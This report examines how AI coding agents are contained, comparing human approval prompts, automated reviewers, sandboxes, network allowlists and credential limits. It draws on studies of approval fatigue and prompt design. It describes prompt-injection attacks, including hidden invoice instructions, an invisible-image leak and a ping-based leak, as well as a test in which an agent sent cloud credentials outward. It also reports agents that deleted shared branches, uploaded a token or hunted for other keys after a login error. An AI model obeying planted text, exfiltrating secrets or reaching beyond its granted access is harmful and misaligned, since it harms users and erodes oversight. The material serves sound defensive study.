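# Containing AI agents in production: human approval, isolation, network allowlists and credentials

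## What AI agents can do and how their actions are limited

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, a file system or an online service, over many steps until it finishes a task. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US government's standards institute, defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. A language model by itself only produces text. The scaffolding is a separate program that turns that text into actions, such as editing a file or sending an email, and an operator can check or stop an action there.

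Programmers have handed more of their work to agents than most other users have. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts coding tools into six levels, from 0 to 5, by what the tool may do alone and what a person still approves. At level 0, the tool suggests the next line and the programmer accepts or ignores it. At level 3, the agent runs commands and installs software on the developer's machine, while the developer approves each command or only the risky ones. At level 4, the developer sees only the finished result, and by then a flaw may already have reached shared systems. The level depends on how the agent is used, so the same agent can operate at level 2 when someone approves every change and at level 4 when it runs unattended in the cloud.

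### One request, step by step

Suppose the owner of a small firm points an agent at a folder of accounts and asks for a summary. The folder holds spreadsheets, bank statements and invoices from suppliers. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle that OpenAI's coding agent Codex follows, and the accounts request would go through much the same one:

1. The host, meaning the program that surrounds the model, assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the owner's request.
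2. The host sends the prompt over the network to the company that runs the model, with a secret in the request's header that identifies the owner's account. So the network and a credential come in before the agent has opened a single file.
3. The model returns a tool call, which is a structured request naming a tool and its arguments: run the command that lists this folder. Nothing has happened on the owner's computer yet.
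4. The host executes the command, with the owner's own rights on that machine unless someone has restricted them. Here the files come in.
5. The host appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole of it back to the model. The model requests the first spreadsheet, then the next, and the text of each file joins the prompt.
6. Some statements are in euros, so the model requests a web page of exchange rates. Last quarter's invoices sit in an online bookkeeping service, and the host needs a second credential to fetch them, one that opens the firm's books.
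7. The model returns an ordinary message with no tool call in it. The loop ends and the owner reads the summary.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* tells developers building on Claude that the model "never runs anything on its own". Between steps 3 and 4, the host can show the proposed command to a person, have another model judge it, or refuse it. An operator can also limit in advance which files the command can open or which network addresses it can reach in step 4.

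An agent's limits also depend on which program runs each tool. Bolin notes that Codex's restrictions cover only its own command-line tool. Tools the user adds from other suppliers have to enforce their own. In the accounts example, the owner could block the command line's internet access, but a bookkeeping connector could still reach the internet freely.

### Injection, credentials and the ways out

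In step 5, the text of the files joins the owner's request in the same prompt, which makes prompt injection possible. In this attack, someone plants instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. A supplier's invoice might include white text on a white page telling the agent to email the bank statements to a certain address. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV ordering the recruiter's software to approve the CV for interview.

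He argues more broadly that SQL injection is a misleading guide to prompt injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and programmers can prevent this completely because a database engine handles commands and stored values differently. A language model predicts the next token (a fragment of text) in a sequence, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. He therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection. Jha and colleagues add that filtering is difficult in practice because software projects are full of legitimate instructions, such as installation steps, that an agent should follow.

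A credential is a secret that a service uses to identify which account a request comes from. Programs commonly use an API key, a long string of characters that they send with each request to an online service's programming interface (its API). Anyone who has the owner's bookkeeping key can read the firm's books. The key identifies an account but doesn't show how the agent got it, so an agent that found a stranger's key in a file could store the firm's documents in the stranger's account.

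A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists the limits a sandbox should place on agents: a restricted view of the files, bounded network access, and no credentials unless someone explicitly grants them. If the owner's sandbox contains only the accounts folder, a command to open the tax returns in another folder fails. Egress is the network traffic that leaves the agent's environment, such as the request for exchange rates. An allowlist names the only destinations that egress may go to. If the list contains only the model's provider and the bookkeeping service, the agent can't reach the exchange-rate page until the owner adds it.

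Exfiltration is the transfer of data to someone not entitled to it, and it can happen without an obvious upload. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from universities and companies including Google and Nvidia, describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS. Planted instructions made the app display an invisible image whose web address contained the user's conversation, so fetching the image sent the conversation to the attacker's server. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison wrote that an agent is exposed to this kind of theft when it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. The accounts agent meets all three conditions once the folder contains a supplier's invoice and the network is open.

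An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with its access. An agent that can only read a copy of the accounts might leak them or summarise them wrongly. With write access and the bank login, it could also destroy the originals and empty the account. Operators often grant too much access without noticing. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its US, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

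### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering report from May 2026, divides the security risks of agents by where the trouble starts.

The first source is user misuse, which can be careless or malicious. A user may ask for a destructive command without understanding it, or tell the agent to skip a check they find annoying. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a malicious case in which an insider asks a software-update agent to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. Because the agent has broad write access, it installs the patch and deletes the evidence in the logs.

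Model misbehaviour means a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, describes such cases from an internal log. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a codebase), and it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. In another, the agent uploaded an engineer's access token for the code-hosting site GitHub to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes the logged incidents to overeagerness, and said at the time that it did not see models pursuing their own goals in practice. It does not expect better models to remove the problem, because they make fewer obvious errors but are also better at finding routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

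The remaining source is outside attackers, who act through the files, tools and web pages an agent reads, or who attack the surrounding software by conventional means.

The same harmful action can come from any of these. For example, an agent might upload a file of passwords and keys to an address outside the company. An employee with a grudge could ask for this. An overeager agent could do it while trying to get a failed job running; Anthropic's log includes an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other keys to try. An attacker could plant a line in a document telling the agent to upload the file, supposedly for "validation". The host receives a nearly identical command in each case.

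Some cases are hard to classify. In a controlled internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it. The colleague pasted it into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the file that holds credentials for Amazon's cloud service, encode the contents and send them to an external address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The attacker in the scenario was an outsider, but a legitimate user entered the instructions, and Anthropic discusses the case as an injection delivered through the user. Other sources classify threats differently. NIST distinguishes between attacks on models, deliberately planted backdoors and uncompromised models that behave badly, and its notice excludes the misuse of agents for cyberattacks. Jha and colleagues put hijacked agents and merely unreliable ones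 in a single class.

The cause matters a good deal to a defence that judges intentions. A reviewer who compares each action with what the user asked for has a fair chance of stopping the invoice's hidden instruction, because the owner never asked for an email. The same reviewer has little reason to stop the agent in the phishing exercise, where the user did ask for the action. A barrier around the agent does not depend on that comparison. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program it runs, and blocking prohibited actions "regardless of their cause". Anthropic likewise says that nobody can exfiltrate credentials from the sandbox if they never enter it.

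### Judging actions and limiting access

Operators therefore have two broad strategies: supervision and containment. Under supervision, either a person or a model can review each proposed action before the host executes it. A person reviews actions through permission prompts, which are dialogs that stop the agent until the person approves or rejects the action. A model acts as an automated reviewer. Under containment, operators decide beforehand what any action can reach and don't review individual actions.

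Anthropic describes the risk of deploying an agent as having two components, how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. Multiplying them gives the expected harm from one kind of failure:

expected harm per task = *p* × *d*

Here *p* is the probability that a failure occurs during a task, and *d* is the damage it does if it occurs. An agent can fail in many ways, so the total expected damage is the sum of *p* × *d* over all of them. Supervision mainly reduces *p*. If the agent proposes a harmful action with probability *q*, and the reviewer lets a fraction *m* of harmful actions through, then *p* = *q* × *m*. Containment mainly reduces *d*, though a barrier can also reduce *p* to zero by making a particular failure impossible.

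This invented example compares human review with limiting the money an agent can access. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful transfer in one task out of 1,000, and each one would lose $100,000. The expected loss is $100 per task. A reviewer who catches nine in ten reduces it to $10. Restricting the agent to an account holding $1,000 reduces it to $1 without a reviewer and 10 cents with one. These averages don't show the size of individual losses. Over 10,000 tasks, the reviewer alone would let through about one loss of $100,000, while the restricted account alone would allow about ten losses of $1,000 each.

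Both factors change. Repeated attempts by an attacker raise *p*. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, single attempts at prompt injection succeeded against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, about 0.1% of the time, and 100 adaptive attempts raised the figure to 5–6%. Like supervision, training a model to resist injection lowers *p* but doesn't make it zero. *d* has been growing as companies give agents more to do. Anthropic says that a year before its report, it would have immediately rejected giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access had since become routine.

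Average attack success rates can also mislead, because they combine trivial failures with serious ones. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), illustrates this with attacks that range from sending a stranger a harmless email to mailing out a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The ransom attack deserves attention even if it rarely succeeds.

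Supervision requires no advance knowledge of what a task will need, but it depends on someone paying attention to the right things. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and users of Claude Code approved roughly 93% of the permission prompts they saw. Since August 2026, a model has judged actions by default on most Claude Code plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The rules that determine which actions need review can also have gaps. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an earlier flaw in Claude Code, which asked for approval before many commands that could send data to unknown addresses but let `ping`, a simple network test, run without asking. An injected instruction could leak a secret by hiding it in the address that `ping` looked up.

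To contain an agent, the operator has to specify in advance what it needs. The usual rule is least privilege, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states for agents as the minimum access necessary for the current task, adjusted as the task changes. This is harder for an agent than for a phone app, whose developer can list its permissions in advance because its purpose is fixed. An agent gets its task in ordinary language and may discover halfway through that it needs something else, such as exchange rates for a summary. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) notes that overly tight limits block legitimate work. A sandbox by itself also doesn't make the agent any harder to fool with prompt injection.

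An agent can still do harm with whatever access its task requires. An agent that summarises accounts has to read them and send their contents to the model's provider, and Anthropic has reported a case in which files left through its own API, which the agent needed in order to work. When an agent's access is tightly restricted, the operator can require fewer approvals, and Anthropic supplies a ready-made container so that Claude Code can run unattended. This is harder with an agent that pays a firm's invoices, because it must be able to make payments. The owner can cap the amount to limit the cost of each mistake, but a person or a model still has to judge whether to pay an invoice from a supplier the firm has never paid before.

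## Why people stop reading repeated approval prompts

When Claude Code launched, the agent could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Anthropic considered this workable because the average user was a developer, who could read a shell command and judge what it would do. Within weeks the company saw approval fatigue, in which reviewers pay less attention to each prompt as prompts accumulate. In the formula *p* = *q* × *m*, the reviewer controls only *m*, the fraction of harmful actions that get through, which seems to depend a good deal on how many harmless actions the reviewer has already approved.

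### What each answer costs the user

Most of a coding agent's requests are routine, such as listing a folder, running the tests or installing a package that the project already uses. The user can approve one with a click, but refusing stops the work and may require the user to explain what the agent should do instead. If the request was harmless, refusing it wasted the user's time.

Users who read approval prompts carefully get little in return. Suppose, for illustration, that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and a proper reading takes 30 seconds. The user then spends 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours, for each dangerous command found. For a firm that would lose $100,000 to that command, this is worthwhile, because eight hours of a developer's time costs far less. But a developer who gets 100 prompts a day spends 50 minutes a day reading them and finds a dangerous command about once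 in two working weeks, and the loss it would cause may fall on the employer or on customers.

Users notice a wrong refusal at once because the agent stops, but they may never notice a wrong approval. If a command copies a file of passwords to a stranger's server and the agent then completes its task, the user sees only the completed task. Anthropic points out that when planted instructions get an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised request.

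*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing coding agents, gives some evidence that people rarely notice when they miss a defect. Participants' confidence stayed about the same across tasks, though their success at finding defects varied substantially. They tested the agent's work and looked over the results, but none of these checks yielded the specific evidence needed to reveal a defect that caused no visible error. Participants were checking an agent's work in general, so the result applies to permission prompts only by analogy.

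Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that someone who wants a task finished is also badly placed to guard against the tool doing it. Their position paper draws on older automation research, which found that people accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong, and that they handle routine decisions by habit. People also find it hard to switch from habit to slow deliberation in the middle of a task, as a rare dangerous prompt requires.

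In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely these people checked an agent depended on how much they trusted it, how important the task was, how rushed they were and what an action might lead to. This is a sensible way to ration attention, but it works less well when a dangerous command resembles the routine ones or arrives an hour before a deadline.

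### Browser warnings and consent dialogs

In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, varying its wording and layout across 12 versions. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily users accepted it. Polite requests and buttons that stressed a free choice made them less likely to accept. They argue that licence agreements had accustomed people to dialogs that leave no real choice, and that people carried the habit over to anything that looked similar. This problem is severe for an agent's permission prompts, because the prompt for deleting a folder can look almost the same as the prompt for listing it.

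The best large-scale field data come from web browsers. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how people responded to 25.4 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Many of these were certificate warnings, which a browser displays when it can't verify a website's identity. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, but a badly configured server produces the same warning, and the browser usually can't tell the two apart. Chrome users continued past 70.2% of certificate warnings, and they were quickest to dismiss the kind they saw most often:

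| Problem with the certificate | Share of Chrome's certificate warnings | Users continued | Time in which users clicked through about half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted issuer | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Wrong site name | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

Akhawe and Felt call this consistent with warning fatigue. The data don't support a much stronger claim, because the three errors differ in more than frequency. For example, an expired certificate often appears on a site that worked last week, so it may surprise people more than a certificate that was never trusted.

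The same study found that users do obey most warnings when those warnings are nearly always right. They continued past only 7.2% of Firefox's malware warnings and 9.1% of its phishing warnings; the figures for Chrome were 23.2% and 18.0%. These warnings came from a list of known bad sites with a negligible rate of false alarms.

At the other extreme, the host displays a permission prompt because an action belongs to a category, such as running a shell command. Usually nothing about the particular action looks wrong. Being a developer may not help much either. Linux users, whom Akhawe and Felt take to be more technical on average, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users.

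### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic published the most direct measurement so far of how people handle an agent's permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they believed was a coding study. The testers worked with the agent in an environment set up for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

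Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command and the other 910 approved it. With a sample this size, chance would move the refusal rate by only about two percentage points either way.

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so these figures compare different people, and Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to swap in the command. Some testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them quickly from the start. Still, the lower refusal rate later in sessions is consistent with both the browser data and the explanation above.

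About 83% of testers approved the command before they had seen many prompts, so fatigue within the session explains only part of the failure. They may have brought the habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have seen no reason to protect a project that wasn't theirs.

That last possibility is the experiment's main weakness. Nobody was risking their own code or their employer's servers. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study of browser warnings in which 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to complete the task. In another study, 53% of all participants continued past a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own login details did. A developer guarding a live database might well do better than 13.6%.

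Other features of the design have the opposite effect. People tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and the planted command was blatant. I doubt a subtler attack would succeed less often against tired reviewers.

Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it published the figures while making its automated reviewer the default. It does not report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, which matters because a person who refuses everything catches every danger. The 13.6% figure is good evidence that human review can fail most of the time, but weaker evidence of how often an engineer would fail on a system they care about.

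Some evidence from real work is consistent with this. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Serious harm meant harm on the level of deleting rows from a live database. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

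People do much better when they expect threats. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. The average player caught about two in three threats, but roughly 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew their task was to spot them. Even so, only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands, and 7% approved every prompt they saw. The rarity of threats in the experiment probably explains part of the gap between its results and the game's, but the two differ in too many other ways to isolate that effect.

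### Three dangerous prompts late in a session

Suppose a developer has answered more than 50 prompts when the agent reads a web page with planted instructions. The agent then proposes three dangerous commands at intervals: upload a private key, delete a backup and open the machine to remote logins. Assume that the late catch rate of 5% applies to each command and that the three decisions are independent.

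- The developer approves all three with probability 0.95³, or about 85.7%.
- The developer catches at least one with probability 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3%.
- The developer catches all three with probability 0.05³, or one chance in 8,000.

People approve an average of 2.85 of the three commands. If they still rejected 17% of commands, as they did early on, the chance of approving all three would be about 57%.

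If the attack needs all three commands to work, one refusal stops it, and the developer has a 14.3% chance of refusing at least one. If each command does its own damage, as here, the developer has to refuse all three to prevent any harm, and the chance of that is one in 8,000.

The assumption of independence is probably too optimistic. An average of 5% could mean that everyone reads one prompt in 20, but it could also mean that 5% of people read every prompt and the rest read none, in which case all three commands would get through 95% of the time. A developer who catches the first command may start reading the other prompts, but that helps only the few who catch one.

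In the earlier example of the $100,000 transfer, a reviewer cut the expected loss from $100 per task to $10. A reviewer who catches 13.6% would cut it only to $86.40, and one who catches 5% only to $95.

### How much the testers added to an automated reviewer

Anthropic ran the same 1,053 commands past auto mode, its automated reviewer, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the model alone blocked 800 and the tester alone blocked 6, and the remaining cells follow by subtraction:

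| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the model could veto a command, together they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands. That is a catch rate of 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the model alone and 13.6% for the testers alone. Adding the testers to the model would therefore have caught about one more command in every 175 dangerous ones.

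The testers also did worst on the commands that the model missed. They refused 6 of the 116 commands that the model allowed, or about 5%. If their misses had been unrelated to the model's, they would have refused about 16. Perhaps the wording of some commands made the danger hard for both to detect.

This calculation describes testers who had to answer every prompt. People might read prompts properly if they saw only the few actions that a model found doubtful, but the experiment didn't test that. It also didn't include a group of reviewers who read everything carefully. Anthropic acknowledged in March 2026 that handing the review to its model is "arguably a regression" for someone who does review every action carefully.

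### Approvals in ordinary use

Claude Code's usage data show how often people approve prompts when no one has planted a dangerous command. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in March 2026 and 97% in August.

The people answering prompts had probably changed, which may explain what looks like growing carelessness. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the company introduced the automated reviewer as a preview on March 24 and opened it to all users on July 10. Manual approval counts no longer included people who switched, and those who stayed may have had different habits or work.

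The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, thirteen times the rate for individual actions. This shows that they will push back on a dialog, but part of the gap comes from the difference between plans and actions. A plan describes the whole job in ordinary language, so a developer can form an opinion about it. Users also have more reasons to reject a plan, since it may be safe and still not be what they wanted.

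Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. It reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python. Python can delete files, read passwords and open network connections, so an agent that may run any Python code can do nearly anything the user can. Anthropic treats the two kinds of rule as practically equivalent, and says the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

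Other users turn the prompts off. About 62% of users had used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of file damage, 80 of which involved actions that users had set the agent to approve automatically.

A standing rule also stays in effect after the mood that prompted it has passed, so a developer who clicks "don't ask again" at the end of a long afternoon won't be asked the next morning either. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against reading repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue.

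### Careful with code, quick with actions

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers who approve agents' actions carelessly are careless in general. They surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, asking how often each person approved seven types of action without close review. These included reading secrets, running destructive commands and connecting to outside services. Overall, 64% often approved at least one type without close review.

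The figure was 61% among the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, and 67% among the rest. That difference is small enough to be chance, so developers who reviewed code carefully were not reliably more careful about their agents' actions.

A developer reviewing code can return to it and compare it with the old version, but a developer reviewing an action has to predict its effects before it happens, often in the middle of other work, and those effects may never appear in the code. One survey result is consistent with this explanation, as developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of what has changed) were less likely to approve four of the more dangerous types of action without careful checking.

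Among surveyed developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more quick approvals than others for six of the seven types of action. A survey taken at one moment can't show why. People who know the risks may rely on watching the agent work, or heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve faster in ways that the adjustment missed.

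The 61% figure includes any developer who often approves at least one of seven types of action. The rates for single types were much lower, from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. All the answers are self-reports from volunteers. Wu and colleagues note that a quick approval can be reasonable when the action is familiar or low-risk, and they don't call the habit a mistake.

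### What experienced users do instead

The same objection applies more strongly to the telemetry. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only the dangerous prompts approves 99.9%, and a person who never reads approves 100%, so a 97% approval rate doesn't show whether users are careful. Users at 97% refuse 3% of prompts, far more than the 0.1% that reviewer would refuse, presumably because the agent has misunderstood the task or chosen a clumsy method. The evidence that people stop reading therefore comes mostly from the experiment, where the right answer was known.

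Experienced users may also give prompts less attention because they supervise the agent differently. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions from early 2026. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same span, the share of work steps that users interrupted rose from about 5% to about 9%. Anthropic's interpretation is that beginners check each step before it happens, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong.

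On that reading, a long-standing user who approves everything may be supervising more effectively than a beginner who clicks through 100 dialogs. But most interruptions seem to concern the quality of the work. In Anthropic's analysis, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was going the wrong way, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

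Interrupting also depends on noticing the problem in time. A developer can stop an agent that is rewriting the wrong file and restore the old version, but can't undo the leak if the agent has already sent a password off the machine. Anthropic says this supervision requires users technical and attentive enough to notice an agent going off course, and that it becomes harder as agents write more ambitious commands and users run several agents at once.

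## Better prompts and rules set in advance

A reviewer who reads every prompt can still approve a harmful command, because a prompt usually shows the command and not its effect. For example, `python3 setup.py` is a routine way to install a Python package, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a similar risk with `cargo build`, which compiles a program written in Rust. If one of the program's components is malicious, the build can read the user's private login key and change their command-line settings.

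Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of the paper's 290 reports of file damage, which date from February 2024 to March 2026. Of the 105, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved an approval prompt with too little information to judge the action (a few involved both). A long prompt can be just as hard to judge. For example, when a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file, the approval prompt displayed a dense script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched for the result.

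People are more likely to report dramatic failures than ordinary ones, so these counts show how review fails but not how often. They also suggest that better wording has limits, since a clearer prompt can't help someone who has turned prompts off. More people might leave them on if prompts were fewer and easier to judge.

### Showing what an action would complete

An action can break the user's instructions even when the command is clear. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send the outside auditor summary totals only. A supplier's note contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient,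 the agent has permission to send files, and the file name looks ordinary. A reviewer who sees only this request can't know that the attachment contains the rows the user wanted to keep private.

Hossain and colleagues built a prompt that supplies the missing history. A recorder outside the model logs every tool call and tracks which files each new file came from. When the agent asks to send the report, the reviewer sees the user's original restriction, the exact file and recipient, and a one-sentence explanation that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the log entries behind that explanation. The prompt doesn't label the request a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the restriction.

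In a test of the design, 80 volunteers each used one of four interfaces, with 20 people per interface. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, six of them harmful, for 960 decisions in total. The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action, and a more detailed version added the exact file, recipient and other settings. The chronological log added the user's restriction and every earlier step in order. The consequence prompt contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the action's effect.

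| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence prompt | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Organising those facts into a consequence prompt, rather than a plain log, lowered harmful approvals by a further 8.3 percentage points. After statistical adjustment the reduction was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The consequence prompt may therefore be no safer than the plain log, although people decided about five seconds faster with it. When the harm depended on several earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 requests with each interface, so the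 prompt gave no advantage.

Even with the best prompt, people approved about one in four harmful requests, though reviewing was their only task. Half the requests were harmful, a far higher share than a developer would see at work, where people pay less attention as harmless prompts accumulate. The error rate in ordinary use would probably be higher. The volunteers were unpaid, and the researchers had not preregistered their analysis.

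Better prompts also take longer to read. At the median times, a developer who gets 100 prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on consequence prompts, compared with about 27 minutes on conventional ones. If, as before, one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and the study's catch rates still hold, a developer reading 1,000 consequence prompts would spend about 4.7 more hours and stop an average of 0.31 more dangerous actions. That is about 15 hours of extra reading for each additional action stopped. The developer would also refuse about 14 in every 100 harmless requests, compared with 8 with conventional prompts.

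These figures assume that the sentence about the consequence is correct, as it was in the user study. In a separate test, the software that produces the sentence flagged 107 of 120 harmful requests, missed 7 and lacked the evidence to classify 6. Hossain and colleagues then let the software block every request that it flagged or couldn't classify. Harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks on one model and from 58 to 7 on another, but each model also completed 4 fewer of 120 legitimate tasks.

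This weakens the case for the prompt. If software can establish that a file contains forbidden rows, it can refuse to send the file without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting people decide the cases where the evidence is incomplete. There could be many of these, because real tools often don't report everything they do. When the researchers removed part of the record, the software detected harm spread over several steps in 51 of 80 cases, down from 69.

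### Rules written before the agent starts

A designer can let users make some decisions once, in advance, instead of improving each approval prompt. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 21 agent products and found that 14 let users write rules, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 15 asked for approval during the work.

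Many of these rules are plain-language instructions that the agent's model has to interpret and obey, so they are not dependable limits unless a program outside the model enforces them. Among the 290 file-damage reports, 56 involved a model that did not follow an explicit instruction. In 28 of them, the instruction had dropped out of the model's input when the host condensed a long session, so the model could not have followed it.

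*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested enforced rules on 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, which included handling email and arranging a trip to the airport. The assigned tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the tasks.

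One group approved or denied every action, while another decided only those that a model referred to them. A third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

People who judged every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task, while those who wrote rules blocked about 40% and the group assisted by a model blocked 53.9%.

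The main reason is that the rule-writers put off most of their decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, 199 of the 245 excessive actions in this group triggered prompts, and people approved 133 of them. The "never" rules blocked 31 actions and the "allow" rules let 15 through.

| Action beyond the task | Approved by people who judged every action | Approved by rule-writers who had chosen "ask" |
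|---|---:|---:|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 100.0% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 73.9% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 65.2% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 61.3% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32.4% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35.3% | 58.6% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 48.4% |

The rule-writers approved each of the seven actions more often. Selection could explain part of the gap, because people who wrote "never" for private information saw no prompts about it, leaving the more permissive people to answer. But selection can't explain the whole gap if the groups were otherwise alike. The people who judged every action approved 40.3% of the excessive ones, which would be about 99 out of 245. Even if all 99 had been among the 199 that the rule-writers saw as prompts, the rule-writers' approval rate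 would have been about 50%, not 67%. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's data can't show the reason.

Assignment to the groups was not fully random, because Yan later recruited more people for the rule-writing group alone. These later recruits don't seem to explain the result, since the rule-writers' shortfall was 25 percentage points in the initial random sample and 20 in the full one, after adjustment. However, only 16 people in the random sample wrote rules, and nobody in the study risked their own money or messages.

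Every action that read private information was excessive, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without stopping any required work. Yet 23 of the 35 rule-writers chose "ask" for this category and only 10 chose "never". They didn't know what would come up that day, and their caution made sense for the other categories. A "never" rule for spending, for example, would have blocked the airport ride as well as the lounge pass.

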